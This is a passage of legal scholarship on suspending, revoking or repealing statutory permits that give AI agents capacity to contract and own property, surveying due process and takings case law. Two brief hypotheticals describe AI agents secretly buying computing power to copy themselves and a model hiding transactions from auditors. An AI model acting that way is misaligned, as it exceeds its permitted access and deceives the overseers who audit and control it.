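An agency can sometimes suspend a licence before it holds a formal hearing, as Barchi's case shows. Be Alert, a horse he trained, finished second at Monticello Raceway in June 1976, and a urine test showed a drug. Barchi said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported his claim that he had not known about the drug. Officials suspended him for 15 days without a formal hearing. The Court held that they could do this because they had probable cause. An expert had reported the drug, and New York's rules presumed that the trainer was at fault unless he showed otherwise.

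But New York also had to give Barchi a prompt hearing after the suspension began, and it had not guaranteed one. The statute set no deadline for the hearing and allowed officials another 30 days to decide, so he could have served his full 15-day suspension before anyone ruled on whether he had done anything wrong. All nine justices agreed that this was unconstitutional. Four of them left open whether he should have had a hearing before the suspension, noting that owners quickly move their horses when a trainer cannot race them and often don't come back.

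In FDIC v Mallen (1988), the Court accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a decision. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, had suspended James Mallen, a bank president, without a hearing after a grand jury charged him with making false statements. The statute entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of asking for one and a decision within 60 days after that. The Court thought this quick enough, partly because the grand jury, an independent body, had already found reason to charge him.

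An agency that wanted to suspend the example permit overnight would need an urgent reason and some reliable evidence. Bank records of large transfers to an unknown account might be enough, but a single alert from monitoring software that often raises false alarms might not be. The hearing would have to follow within weeks. Barchi's 15-day suspension required a faster decision than Mallen's, and an AI agent that loses its customers within hours might argue that even a few weeks is too long. The agency could weaken that argument by suspending only the power to make new contracts and large transfers, and letting the agent keep paying its lender.

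Existing licensing laws offer some models for an emergency clause. New York's administrative procedure law, described in a footnote to the Court's opinion in Barchi's case, lets an agency suspend a licence at once if its order states that public health, safety or welfare requires emergency action. The agency must then begin proceedings promptly. A New York court cancelled a racetrack vet's suspension because the racing board had made no such finding. Under the federal statute in OpenJurist's *7 USC 252*, the Secretary of Agriculture may revoke a licence for a warehouse that stores farm products, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, if there has been a material breach or exorbitant charges. The Secretary may also suspend a licence temporarily.

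### The chance to put things right

Federal agencies have a further duty under section 558(c) of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, the main statute on how they make decisions. Before an agency starts proceedings to withdraw, suspend or revoke a licence, it must tell the licensee in writing what facts or conduct might justify doing so. It must also give the licensee a chance to show that it complies with the law, or to start complying.

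Suppose the example agent's holdings rise to $5.2 million because a customer pays early. The agency would have to warn the agent before revoking its licence, and the agent could avoid revocation by spending or giving away $200,000. The section does not itself promise a full hearing. Its wording is not limited to licences that count as property, so in principle it covers permits that are revocable at will. But if an agency may revoke a permit for no reason, the agent may have no breach to correct.

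The agency can skip the warning if the breach was wilful, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. Courts have not always set a high standard for wilfulness, which may seem hard to prove about software. In Goodman v Benson (1961), a federal appeals court treated a breach as wilful if the licensee intended the prohibited act or carelessly disregarded the rules, whatever the motive. An agency might meet that standard by showing that the AI agent had the rule in its instructions and broke it anyway. The safety exception would cover the most alarming cases, such as an AI agent that secretly buys computing power to run copies of itself.

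Section 558(c) can also extend a permit past its term. If a licensee applies for renewal on time and according to the agency's rules, a licence for a continuing activity does not expire until the agency makes a final decision on the application. If the agency took a year to decide the example agent's application, the agent would automatically keep its capacity for a fourth year. This could seriously weaken a scheme that relies on permits expiring. Congress could avoid the problem by making the permit non-renewable or by exempting it from section 558(c), but the Administrative Procedure Act requires a later statute to make such an exemption expressly.

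### Ending every permit at once

All of these rules concern a decision about a particular licensee. If Congress repealed the whole scheme because it had changed its mind about AI agents, it would not have to hold a hearing for each licensee.

The main authority is Bi-Metallic Investment Co v State Board of Equalization (1915). Colorado officials had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 per cent, and an owner complained that nobody had heard its objections. Justice Holmes wrote that when a rule applies to more than a few people, they cannot all have a direct say in it, and that their protection is their power over those who make the rule. He distinguished an earlier Denver case in which a small number of owners were entitled to a hearing when officials charged them for paving a street according to how much each property benefited.

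The Court took the same approach to modern benefits in Atkins v Parker (1985). Congress had changed the food stamp formula slightly, reducing benefits for thousands of families in Massachusetts. Food stamps were property for due process purposes, but the families had no right to individual hearings on the change. Congress had altered the entitlement itself, so the legislative process was all the process they were due.

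Congress could therefore end every AI permit by repealing the statute, even if each permit was revocable only for cause. Whether it would have to pay for the unexpired months is a separate question. Holmes's reasoning applies less well to AI agents because they cannot vote, although their developers and customers can. It would also be harder to apply if only one or two agents held permits, since a general repeal would then look much like a decision about those agents.

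A safety problem with one AI model could be harder to classify. Suppose that 3,000 registered agents run on the same model, and tests show that the model sometimes hides transactions from auditors. The agency could adopt a general rule that no agent using that model may hold a permit. That rule looks like the Denver valuation, because it rests on a fact about the model and not on what any one agent has done. But if the agency revoked the permits because those agents had hidden transactions, each agent could deny it and would have a much stronger claim to a hearing.

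## Would withdrawal be a taking that must be paid for?

Whether Congress would have to pay for ending AI permits early depends on another part of the Fifth Amendment, the Takings Clause: "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation". The Clause lets the government take property as long as it pays, and the Fourteenth Amendment applies the same rule to the states.

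The government would probably owe nothing for ending the example agent's power to make contracts, but it would probably have to pay if it kept the agent's $2 million. Both answers are inferences from cases about other subjects, such as taxis, raisins and pesticides. They also assume that the Takings Clause can protect an AI agent as an owner.

### Property that earns a hearing but no payment

A licence that entitles its holder to a hearing does not necessarily count as property under the Takings Clause. Courts consider whether the holder has the powers that owners normally have, such as selling a thing or keeping other people from using it, and whether the government reserved a power to end the interest.

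One reason for the difference is cost. If the government had to pay for taking away any interest that carries a right to a hearing, Congress would have had to compensate thousands of families for the food stamp cuts at issue in Atkins v Parker.

American Pelagic Fishing Co v United States (2004) shows how hard it can be to get compensation for a lost licence. The company had refitted a large trawler and obtained federal permits to catch mackerel and herring in the Atlantic. Congress then cancelled the permits and set size limits that kept the ship out. A trial court awarded the company about $37 million, but a federal appeals court reversed. It held that the permits were not property under the Takings Clause, partly because the government could suspend or revoke them, and that owning a ship did not include a right to fish in federal waters.

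Taxi medallions, the licences that many American cities require for each cab, look more like property because owners can often sell, lease and borrow against them. Most courts have still refused to treat them as property under the Clause, according to Suska's *Regulatory Takings and Ridesharing* (2016). He found an exception in Boonstra v City of Chicago (1991), where an Illinois court considered a ban on transferring medallions and held that medallions were property because they were "securely and durably owned and marketable".

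The example permit falls somewhere between the fishing permits and the Chicago medallions. It lasts for a fixed term and the government needs a reason to revoke it, but nothing in the statute lets the agent sell it.

### The tests, in order

A court first asks whether the claimant owned property. If so, it asks whether the government appropriated the property (took it over or handed it to someone else) or only regulated its use.

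According to the Congressional Research Service's *Takings Decisions of the U.S. Supreme Court*, the Clause protected owners only from appropriations and physical invasions from 1870 to 1922. That changed with Pennsylvania Coal Co v Mahon (1922). Pennsylvania had barred mining that would make the ground under houses sink, so a coal company could not dig coal it owned. Justice Holmes wrote that a regulation that "goes too far" is a taking.

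Thomas (2017), in *"Property" and Investment-Backed Expectations in Ridesharing Regulatory Takings Claims*, lists two kinds of regulation that are takings almost automatically. The first kind forces an owner to accept a permanent physical invasion, however small. The Supreme Court applied this rule to a law that made landlords accept a small cable television box on their buildings. The second kind removes all economically beneficial use of a property. The Court developed that rule for land.

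Courts judge most other regulations by the three factors the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Penn Central Transportation Company v. City of New York* (1978). New York had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build a 50-storey office tower above it because the terminal was a protected landmark. The owner could still run the terminal as a station and rent out the shops inside, and the Court found no taking.

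The first factor is economic impact. A court compares what the owner lost with the value of the whole asset, so the result depends heavily on what it counts as the whole. Suppose the example agent would have made $900,000 in its remaining 18 months, the same as in its first 18. The loss is total if the court counts only those remaining months, half if it counts the full three-year permit, and less than a third if it also counts the $2 million the agent keeps. The Supreme Court has told judges to look at the asset as a whole, which favours the government. Suska notes that losses of 75 and 87.5 per cent were not enough for a taking in two earlier cases, although those decisions may have depended on a special rule for harmful uses of land.

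The second factor is how far the regulation interferes with "distinct investment-backed expectations", a phrase whose meaning is unclear. It may be meant to exclude speculative profits, and may also exclude claims by people who bought cheaply because they knew the rules might change.

The third factor is the character of the government's action. A physical invasion counts heavily against the government, while a public programme that adjusts the benefits and burdens of economic life usually doesn't. A repeal of all AI permits would look like such a programme. A statute that cancelled only the permit of an agent that had become rich would be harder to defend.

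### Limits on sale and outright appropriation

Money, equipment and computing time are personal property, which covers most things other than land. Owners of personal property get less protection against regulation than landowners do.

The main authority for this is Lucas v South Carolina Coastal Council (1992), a case about land. David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, and the state then barred him from building houses on them. The Supreme Court held that a regulation that leaves land with no economic use is a taking, unless existing law already ruled out the use the owner wanted. Justice Scalia added that the owner of personal property, by contrast, should know that "new regulation might even render his property economically worthless", because states have traditionally kept close control of commercial dealings. If a change in the law made the example agent's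 specialised equipment useless, the agent could not rely on the automatic rule that helped Lucas.

In Andrus v Allard (1979), traders owned Native American artefacts decorated with eagle feathers. Federal law banned the sale of such objects, even those acquired lawfully before the ban. The traders could still keep the artefacts, give them away, leave them to their heirs or charge people to see them. The Court held that the ban was not a taking, and considered lost future profits a weak basis for a claim.

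The raisin growers in Horne v Department of Agriculture (2015) won because the government demanded the raisins themselves. To keep prices up, a federal programme required growers to set aside part of their crop for the government without payment, including 47 per cent in one season. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that a limit on how many raisins growers could sell might have had the same economic effect without being a taking. But he held that the government must pay when it takes possession of personal property, just as it must for land. He reasoned that people may expect the government to regulate their personal property, but not to take it away.

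By the same reasoning, the government could probably stop the agent from spending its $2 million on new deals, but it would probably have to pay compensation if it moved the money to the Treasury.

### What the taxi cases decided

The closest cases about licences came from Milwaukee and Chicago. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided both in October 2016, in opinions by Judge Richard Posner.

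Milwaukee stopped issuing new taxi permits in 1992. Owners could sell their permits, but the city did not replace those that lapsed, so the number fell from about 370 to 320 and the price rose as high as $150,000. A state court held that the cap violated Wisconsin's constitution. The city then held a lottery for 100 new permits, which drew 1,700 applicants, and in 2014 it removed the limit. The existing companies claimed the city had taken their property.

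Posner (2016), in *Joe Sanfelippo Cabs, Inc. v. City of Milwaukee*, agreed that the permits were property but thought the takings claim close to absurd. A permit gave the companies a right to operate a taxi, which they still had, but had never given them a right to keep others out. The 1992 ordinance had no fixed duration, so the city could repeal it at any time. Some aldermen had apparently thought that the ordinance legally protected the permits' value, but others had warned that it might change. Posner said that the case might have been different if the city had contracted to freeze the number of permits for 50 years to encourage owners to invest.

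The example permit does have a fixed term. If Congress promised agents three years to attract investment, then repealed the scheme after 18 months, the agents would have a somewhat better claim than the Milwaukee companies. But a term in a statute is not necessarily a contract, and Congress would have promised much less than a 50-year freeze.

Chicago's taxi owners objected to an ordinance that let Uber and similar services compete under lighter rules. Posner (2016), in *Illinois Transportation Trade Association v. City of Chicago*, rejected their claim too. He wrote that a licence to run a coffee shop does not let its holder stop a tea shop from opening. A takings claim by an AI agent that lost customers because the government issued thousands more permits would fail for the same reason.

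But Posner also wrote that a version of the owners' claim "would have merit" if Chicago had confiscated the medallions. He did not have to decide that case, so the remark does not bind later courts, but his reasoning is still relevant here. Nobody in Chicago could own a taxi without a medallion, so confiscating the medallion would in effect have meant confiscating the car as well, although the company might have been able to convert the car to another use.

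The same could happen to the example agent. An agent without legal capacity cannot own anything, so if the government ended its capacity overnight and made no arrangements for its holdings, the agent would lose its $2 million as well as its permit. A court that followed Posner's reasoning might treat that as confiscation, even if the statute referred only to the permit.

Later in the Chicago opinion, Posner wrote that a legislature may change or abolish an entitlement it has created. Quoting an earlier case, he said that otherwise "statutes would be ratchets", because governments could never take rights back without paying the people who held them. This seems to conflict with his remark about confiscation. One way to reconcile the two is to say that a legislature may end a right that exists only because of a statute, but must pay if it also removes ordinary property that depended on that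 right.

### Did the courts ask the wrong question?

Thomas, a takings lawyer, thinks the courts in the taxi cases erred at the first step, when they decided whether medallions were property. He would treat them as property under both the Takings Clause and the Due Process Clause, then ask what owners reasonably expected when they bought them. He sees no good reason why someone may rely on a welfare entitlement but not on a licence that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. He makes the same criticism of a Georgia decision and of a Boston one in which the court held that medallion owners had no property interest in the market value that came from strict regulation.

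In *Cats and Dogs and the Takings Clause*, Spillane defends Posner. He argues that a medallion never guaranteed a particular level of profit, and that companies that bid up the price took an ordinary business risk. He adds that if competition counted as a taking, the owners of horse-drawn cabs could have demanded payment when motor taxis arrived.

Suska shares some of Thomas's doubts. He thinks courts confused two questions when they relied on how mild a regulation was to decide whether the medallion was property at all. But he still concluded that Chicago's owners would lose under the Penn Central factors. Medallions had fallen in value by about 25 per cent after the ordinance, and owners could still use them to earn a living by picking up people who hailed them in the street.

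Suska infers buyers' expectations from medallion prices. In July 2012, before the change, an owner could lease out a Chicago medallion for $18,200 a year. If that income had been certain to continue for ever, buyers would have valued it roughly like a long-term government bond, which then yielded 2.59 per cent. At that yield, the medallion would have been worth about $702,000. The average medallion actually sold for $360,000, so buyers already expected that the income might not last. Suska accepts that part of the discount reflected other risks, such as new technology, but he attributes much of it to the chance that the city would change the rules. An owner who paid less because of that risk has a weak claim to compensation if the city does change them.

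On these figures, Thomas's approach might not have helped the taxi owners much, but it would change how courts handle such claims. A judge can dismiss a claim early by deciding that a permit is not property, whereas a claim about expectations needs evidence, such as what officials told investors and how much the investors paid. Thomas wants juries to weigh that evidence. An AI agent with a federal permit would benefit less, because large takings claims against the United States go to the Court of Federal Claims, which has no juries.

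### Conditions announced in advance

In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto Co* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how far a licensing statute shapes what a company can expect. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it had to submit to register its pesticides for sale. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to use the data to assess competitors' applications and to disclose some of it to the public.

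The Court held that the data were property, to the extent that Missouri law protected them as trade secrets. Whether the EPA's plans would be a taking depended on when Monsanto had submitted them, because Congress had changed the rules twice:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law told it | Could use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | The pesticide statute did not mention use or disclosure of the data | No |
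| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The statute promised to protect data designated as trade secrets | Yes |
| From 1 October 1978 | The statute set out when the EPA could use or disclose the data | No |

Under the last set of rules, Monsanto knew the conditions and submitted its data anyway, in exchange for the right to sell pesticides. The Court said this could hardly be a taking, as long as the conditions were rationally related to a legitimate government interest. Before 1972 Monsanto had no promise, and a company in a heavily regulated industry should have realised that the government might one day disclose its data. Only the explicit promise in the middle period gave it a reasonable expectation.

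A legislature that wants the power to end AI permits without paying compensation should therefore state that power before anyone invests. If the statute allowed Congress to end all permits on 90 days' notice, the agent could hardly claim that it expected three full years. If the statute guaranteed that no permit would end early unless its holder broke a condition, the agent would be more like Monsanto in the middle period. The example permit is closer to the second case, because it has a fixed term and a list of grounds for revocation. But it includes no promise that Congress won't change the statute, and a court might not infer one.

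Announcing a condition in advance may not be enough to justify taking the agent's money. In the raisin case, the government argued that growers had accepted the programme by choosing to sell raisins, just as Monsanto had accepted disclosure by choosing to register pesticides. The Court replied that selling produce was not a special benefit that a government could grant in return for giving up property. An AI agent's power to trade would come entirely from a statute, so the government's argument would be stronger than it was against the growers. But requiring the agent to hand over everything it owns when its permit ends would be far harsher than requiring disclosure of safety data, and a court might doubt that the condition served a legitimate purpose.

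### Interests that were revocable from the start

*Dames & Moore v Regan* (1981) concerned rights acquired under revocable licences. After Iranians seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, President Carter froze Iran's assets in the United States. Treasury rules voided any court order against those assets unless the government had licensed it, and allowed the government to revoke a licence at any time. The government then allowed creditors to obtain attachments, which are court orders that hold property to secure a possible judgment. The engineering company Dames & Moore claimed about $3.4 million for studies for an Iranian nuclear power plant, and obtained attachments against Iranian assets.

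In January 1981 the United States agreed to cancel the attachments as part of the deal that freed the hostages. The company argued that only the licences had been revocable, and that the attachments it had obtained under them were its own property. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that because an unlicensed attachment was void and every licence was revocable, the company had never had a property interest that would support a claim for compensation. The Court gave the same answer on the day of that ruling in another company's case, *Iran National Airlines Corp. v. Marschalk Co., Inc* (1981).

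The example agent might similarly argue that its permit was revocable but its $2 million is its own. The government could reply that the agent acquired the money under the permit and should lose both.

The engineering company's claim for unpaid work was separate from the attachments, and the agreement with Iran sent it to an international tribunal. The Court expressly left open whether suspending the claim in American courts was a taking. Justice Powell would have left the question of the attachments open too, and he wrote that the government must pay if it uses citizens' lawful claims as "bargaining chips" in foreign policy.

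The company's attachment was a hold on Iran's assets that required the government's permission. The agent's $2 million is more like the company's claim for its fee, because customers paid the agent that money for work. The permit made it lawful for the agent to earn and own the money, but the government never had any claim to it. A court could therefore apply Dames & Moore to the permit but not to the money.

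### Can a government redefine property as its own?

States usually decide what counts as property, so a legislature might try to declare by law that money held by an AI agent had always belonged to the state. The Supreme Court has rejected several similar attempts.

In Webb's Fabulous Pharmacies v Beckwith (1980), the buyer of a failing company's assets deposited about $1.8 million with a Florida court while creditors made their claims. The money earned more than $100,000 in interest, and the county kept it, on top of a separate fee for its services. Florida's highest court said the deposit was public money while the lower court held it. The US Supreme Court held that a state could not turn private property into public property just by calling it public. Interest belongs to whoever owns the money that earns it, so the county had taken the creditors' property.

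The Court extended this in Phillips v Washington Legal Foundation (1998) to interest on small sums that Texas lawyers held for clients. The state used the interest to pay for legal services for the poor, and a client could not have earned anything on such a sum held separately. The Court still held that the interest was the client's property, although it left open whether Texas had taken it and what compensation would be due.

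In Tyler v Hennepin County (2023), Geraldine Tyler owed about $15,000 in property tax, interest and penalties on her flat in Minneapolis. The county took the flat, sold it for $40,000 and kept all of the money. Minnesota law gave her no right to the extra $25,000. The Court unanimously held that she had stated a claim for a taking. It relied on a tradition going back to Magna Carta that a government may take only as much as a debtor owes. It also noted that Minnesota gave the surplus back to the debtor when private creditors sold property.

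The EPA made a related argument against Monsanto, that the federal pesticide statute overrode whatever property rights Missouri had created. The Court answered that if Congress could remove property rights that way, the Takings Clause would mean very little.

These cases protect kinds of property that the law has long recognised. An AI system's power to make contracts has no such history, so the cases would do little to stop a legislature from defining that power narrowly at the outset, for example by stating that a permit is not property. Cash in a bank account, by contrast, is a highly traditional form of property. The government's best reply would be that no AI system has ever owned cash, and that Congress may limit an AI agent's ownership as it likes because a recent statute created it. A court might accept that if the limits were in the original statute. If Congress added them after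 the agent had earned its $2 million, the case would look much more like the one in Florida.

### Three ways to end the example permit

Suppose the agent has broken no condition and the government has simply changed its mind. It could end the permit in at least three ways.

| Form of withdrawal | Where the $2 million goes | Would the government owe compensation? | How sure is this? |
|---|---|---|---|
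| Ban on new contracts | It stays with the agent | Probably not | Fairly sure, less so if the statute promised three full years |
| Supervised wind-down | To the agent or its nominee, after debts | Probably not | Moderately sure |
| Seizure | To the government | Probably yes | Very sure if the agent counts as a protected owner |

If withdrawal only barred new contracts, the agent could finish its existing work and keep what it owned. Its position would be much like that of the artefact traders, who kept their artefacts but could no longer sell them. The agent would lose future profits, but courts rarely require payment for those under the Takings Clause. A total ban on new contracts could cause trouble because it would also stop the agent from selling its equipment or unused computing time. An exception for selling off assets would make the government's position safer.

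In a supervised wind-down, an official would finish or transfer the agent's contracts, sell its assets and pay its debts. If the official repaid the $400,000 loan in cash, $1.6 million would be left, along with the equipment and the computing time. The agent could keep the remainder if the statute left it just enough capacity to own money. Otherwise the remainder would go to a nominee, such as a trust the agent had chosen in advance.

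A wind-down interferes more than a ban on new contracts because the official takes control of the agent's property. Bank closures suggest that this need not be a taking. In Golden Pacific Bancorp v United States (1994), a federal appeals court rejected a takings claim after regulators had closed a bank and appointed a receiver. Bank owners know that regulators can do this, and the agent would have known too if the AI statute had described the wind-down from the start. The government's case would be weaker if the wind-down first appeared in the law that ended the scheme. If the official rushed the sale and sold the $600,000 of computing time for half its value, the agent might claim the other $300,000, though a court could well treat that loss as an ordinary cost of closing a business.

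The choice of nominee also matters. The Court explained in *Monsanto* that a taking depends on what the owner loses, not on whether the government gains anything. If Congress ordered the official to give the remaining money to the agent's developer, or to a charity Congress had picked, the agent would lose it just as completely as if the Treasury kept it.

Seizure is the easiest case legally. The government would be appropriating money, as the county did in Florida, and could not defend this as a mere limit on use. Just compensation for $2 million in cash is $2 million, so the government would gain nothing unless nobody was entitled to claim it. If the government took over the agent's contract and used the remaining $600,000 of computing time itself, it would probably have to pay for that too, because the Court has treated valid contracts as property under the Clause since at least 1934.

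### Forfeiture for wrongdoing

The result could be different if the agent had broken the law. Governments can confiscate, without compensation, the proceeds of a crime and property used to commit it. In Bennis v Michigan (1996), a man had used a car he owned jointly with his wife to meet a prostitute, and Michigan confiscated it. The Supreme Court held that the state did not have to pay the wife for her share, although she had not known about the crime, because it had lawfully acquired the car through forfeiture.

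A forfeiture needs a statute that authorises it and a fair procedure for proving the offence. If the example agent had made $300,000 by defrauding customers and the other $1.7 million honestly, a court could order it to give up the $300,000, but it would not automatically lose the rest. If Salib and Goldstein's condition ended recognition of everything an AI owned, the agent would lose its honest earnings too.

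The Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines limits how much a government can confiscate as punishment. In United States v Bajakajian (1998), a man tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without making the report the law required. The money was lawfully his, and he was taking it abroad to repay a debt. The government wanted all of it, but the Court held that taking it all would be grossly disproportionate to a reporting offence. If the example agent accidentally went $200,000 over its limit, a court might let the government confiscate the excess. It would be much less likely to let the government take everything the agent had, assuming that the Eighth Amendment protected the agent at all.

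## Can a statute keep an entitlement from vesting?

A legislature that wants the option of ending AI permits without paying compensation can reserve that power in the statute that creates them. American legislatures have written such reservation clauses for about two hundred years, and courts have usually enforced them. A well-written clause would probably stop the example permit from becoming a vested right. It would have much less effect on the $2 million the agent has earned, and it might not work if an official had made the agent a separate promise or if another federal statute conflicted with it.

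### Why legislatures began to reserve powers

The clauses were a response to two early Supreme Court decisions on the Contracts Clause of the US Constitution, which forbids states from passing any law "impairing the Obligation of Contracts".

The first, Fletcher v Peck (1810), arose from Georgia's 1795 sale of about 35 million acres for less than two cents an acre. The buyers had bribed most of the legislators. The next legislature cancelled the sale, but by then some of the land had passed to people who had taken no part in the bribery. Chief Justice Marshall held that the original grant was a contract, and that Georgia could not take the land back from later buyers who had paid for it in good faith.

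Nine years later the Court extended this protection from land to a legal status that government had created. According to *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (2021), the dispute began when the trustees of Dartmouth College removed its president, John Wheelock, in 1815. New Hampshire's legislature amended the college's charter to create a new board, which reinstated him. The old trustees sued and won. The Court held in *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819) that the charter, which the British Crown had granted in 1769, was a contract. Campbell's *Dartmouth College as a Civil Liberties Case* describes the rule as protecting any private corporation's charter from arbitrary amendment or repeal by a state.

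An AI permit would confer much of what a corporate charter does, since its holder could make contracts and own property in its own name. If a state issued AI permits without reserving the power to change or revoke them, the holders could argue that the Dartmouth rule protected their permits. The example permit is federal, and the Contracts Clause does not bind Congress. But Congress has copied the states' reservation clauses, and court decisions about those clauses are a good guide to what a federal one could do.

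Justice Joseph Story suggested a remedy in his separate opinion in the Dartmouth case, which was for the legislature to reserve the power to amend or repeal a charter. That power would then be a term of the contract, so using it would not break the contract. The U.S. Supreme Court later recounted this history in Greenwood v Freight Co (1881). A Massachusetts court had made the same point in 1806, and states quickly adopted Story's suggestion. New Jersey put such a clause in a bank charter in 1824. In 1831 Massachusetts made every future charter subject to amendment or repeal "at the pleasure of the legislature".

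Massachusetts at first made an exception for charters of limited duration, which it could repeal only if the company had broken its charter or was otherwise in default. That exception was gone from the state's statutes by 1860. Like those charters, the example permit has a fixed term, in this case three years, and the government can revoke it only for a breach. The legislators of 1831 seem to have thought that a company chartered for a limited term should at least be secure for that term, and an AI agent that had planned on having three years would make the same argument.

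A general clause can also cover later grants that do not mention it. South Carolina passed one in 1841, then amended a railroad company's charter to exempt the company from tax. The amendment did not mention repeal, and the state later taxed the company. In *Tomlinson v. Jessup* (1872), the Supreme Court held that the 1841 law applied to the exemption and allowed the state to change or revoke the charter contract. A clause in the first statute of a staged AI scheme could therefore cover later stages, unless a later legislature excluded them.

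### What a state can do without a clause

A state that failed to reserve any power to withdraw an entitlement would still have two arguments. One is that it never granted what the holder claims. In 1785 Massachusetts chartered a company to build a toll bridge across the Charles River, where a ferry had earned money for Harvard College. The company had to pay Harvard £200 a year and hand the bridge to the state after 40 years, a term the legislature later extended to 70, according to U.S. Supreme Court records. In 1828 the state chartered a second bridge nearby, which would be free to cross once its builders had recovered their costs. The first company lost its business and sued.

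In Charles River Bridge v Warren Bridge (1837), Chief Justice Taney held, over Justice Story's dissent, that courts should read public grants narrowly. The charter contained no promise by the state to bar a competing bridge, and the Court would not imply one.

Reading a grant narrowly does not help a state that has made a clear promise. Minneapolis had given a street railway a franchise to charge five cents a ride, then tried to make it sell six tickets for 25 cents. The Court ruled for the railway in *City of Minneapolis v. Minneapolis Street Railway Company* (1910), because the Contracts Clause protects whatever a franchise plainly grants. An AI agent could not easily argue that a bare permit implied a stable market or a right to renewal, but it could make a much better case if a statute guaranteed it a three-year term.

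The other argument is that a legislature cannot bargain away certain powers. In 1867 Mississippi chartered a lottery company for 25 years in return for $5,000 and a share of its receipts. The state soon adopted a new constitution that banned lotteries, and then it went to court to close the company. Chief Justice Waite held in Stone v Mississippi (1880) that one legislature cannot prevent later ones from protecting public health and morals, so the company had paid only for a permission that the state could withdraw.

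A state could probably rely on Stone's case if it found that AI agents were defrauding people or gaining access to weapons. The case would be harder to rely on if the agents had behaved well and the state merely wanted their customers to use someone else. A legislature can't know in advance which reason a government will have, so it would be unwise to depend on this argument instead of writing a clause into the statute.

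### What repeal ends and what survives it

Greenwood's case is the closest authority on the difference between an AI agent's capacity and its holdings. In 1867 Massachusetts chartered the Marginal Freight Railway Company to run a railway through the streets of Boston. In 1872 it passed an act that repealed that charter and chartered the Union Freight Railroad Company to use the same streets and take over the track. Marginal's directors declined to sue, so Greenwood, a shareholder from New York, did. He argued that the state had in effect transferred one company's property to another.

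He lost. Justice Miller wrote that a legislature which may repeal a charter at its pleasure does not have to give a reason, and that courts do not decide whether the repeal was fair. Marginal could no longer run cars through Boston, but it kept whatever right it had to its horses, harness, stables, rolling stock, cash and the debts owed to it. Union had to pay for any track it took. If the legislature provided no procedure for protecting those rights, the courts would protect them as best they could.

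By analogy, repeal would end the example agent's power to make new contracts, but the agent would keep its $2 million and its equipment. The $600,000 of prepaid computing time is a contract claim, and Miller thought such claims survived unless they depended by their nature on the powers in the charter. This claim would probably survive, because somebody else could use the computing time even if an agent that can no longer trade has little use for it.

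One weakness in the analogy is that anyone can own a horse, but an AI system can own nothing without its permit. Under Miller's test, repeal ended a power if it depended solely on the charter and private people could not exercise it under the general law. The government could therefore argue that the AI system's ownership depended solely on the permit and ended with it. The best reply is that a dissolved company cannot own a horse either, and the Court still protected the property. But it did so for the benefit of shareholders and creditors, so the agent's lender could use that reasoning more easily than the agent could.

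Congress's reserved power has the same limit. In the Sinking Fund Cases (1879), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a statute that made the Pacific railroads set aside money to pay their debts, because Congress had reserved the power to amend their charters. The Court added that everyone agreed such a power could not let Congress take away property a company had already acquired.

A clause may also not cover a separate agreement with another public body. A water company in Superior, Wisconsin, had a contract under which the city would either buy its plant or extend its franchise. Wisconsin's constitution reserved the power to alter or repeal acts of incorporation, but in 1923 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to apply that power to the company's contract rights because state courts had not clearly read it that broadly in earlier decisions. If the example agent had a two-year contract to plan bus routes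 for a city, a clause about "permits" might not release the city from that contract.

### Reserved powers and federal promises

The best-known federal reservation clause is in the Social Security Act of 1935, in which Congress reserved "the right to alter, amend, or repeal any provision". Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, paid into the system for 19 years before he retired. In 1956 the government deported him for having been a Communist in the 1930s, and stopped his pension under a law passed after he had made most of his payments. In Flemming v Nestor (1960), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that he had no accrued property right to the pension. The Court relied partly on the reservation clause, and reasoned that Congress had to be able to adjust the system as conditions changed. But it said that due process would forbid a completely arbitrary cut.

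Nestor's case is a weak precedent for taking the example agent's money. His contributions were taxes that never bought him a share of a fund, whereas the agent earned its money from customers.

The same clause defeated a claim based on written agreements. States could bring their employees into Social Security by signing an agreement with the federal government, and the Act originally let them leave on two years' notice. In 1983 Congress ended that right, even for states that had already given notice. California and some of its public agencies sued, and a trial court found a taking. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Bowen v. Public Agencies Opposed To Social Security Entrapment* (1986), and said that courts should be "extremely reluctant" to read such agreements as giving up the reserved power. According to a Social Security Administration summary, the clause had put California on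 notice that Congress might change the agreements as well as the Act.

A government sometimes has to pay when it changes the law after making a specific promise. In the 1980s, when hundreds of American savings banks were failing, regulators persuaded healthier ones to take them over. In 1981 Glendale Federal merged with a Florida bank whose liabilities exceeded its assets by about $734 million. Regulators let Glendale treat that gap as an asset called goodwill, count it towards the capital that the law required, and write it off over 40 years. Congress ended this treatment in 1989, and many banks suddenly had less capital than the law required.

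In United States v Winstar Corp (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts with Glendale and two other banks. Congress was free to change the rules, but the government had to pay damages because regulators had promised the banks a particular treatment in exchange for taking on heavy losses. Glendale eventually recovered about $381 million.

The agency that runs the AI scheme could make the same mistake. Suppose another AI agent is about to fail, and the agency persuades the example agent to take over its unfinished contracts by promising that the example permit will last the full three years. If Congress repeals the scheme six months later, the example agent could sue for breach of that promise. It might then recover some of the $900,000 it expected to earn, which it could not do with a takings claim.

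### How disclaimers have worked in practice

Congress has sometimes gone beyond reserving a power and declared that a valuable permission is not property. Ranchers, broadcasters and power companies have all held such permissions.

Under the Taylor Grazing Act of 1934, a permit to graze animals on federal land creates no "right, title, interest, or estate" in the land. The Supreme Court gave effect to this provision in United States v Fuller (1973). The Fullers ran a ranch in Arizona that combined their own land with a much larger area of federal land. The government took 920 acres of their own land, which were worth more because of the grazing permits on the neighbouring federal land. The Court held, five to four, that the government did not have to pay for that extra value, because it could have revoked the permits. Justice Powell, dissenting, thought the government should pay what any other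 buyer would.

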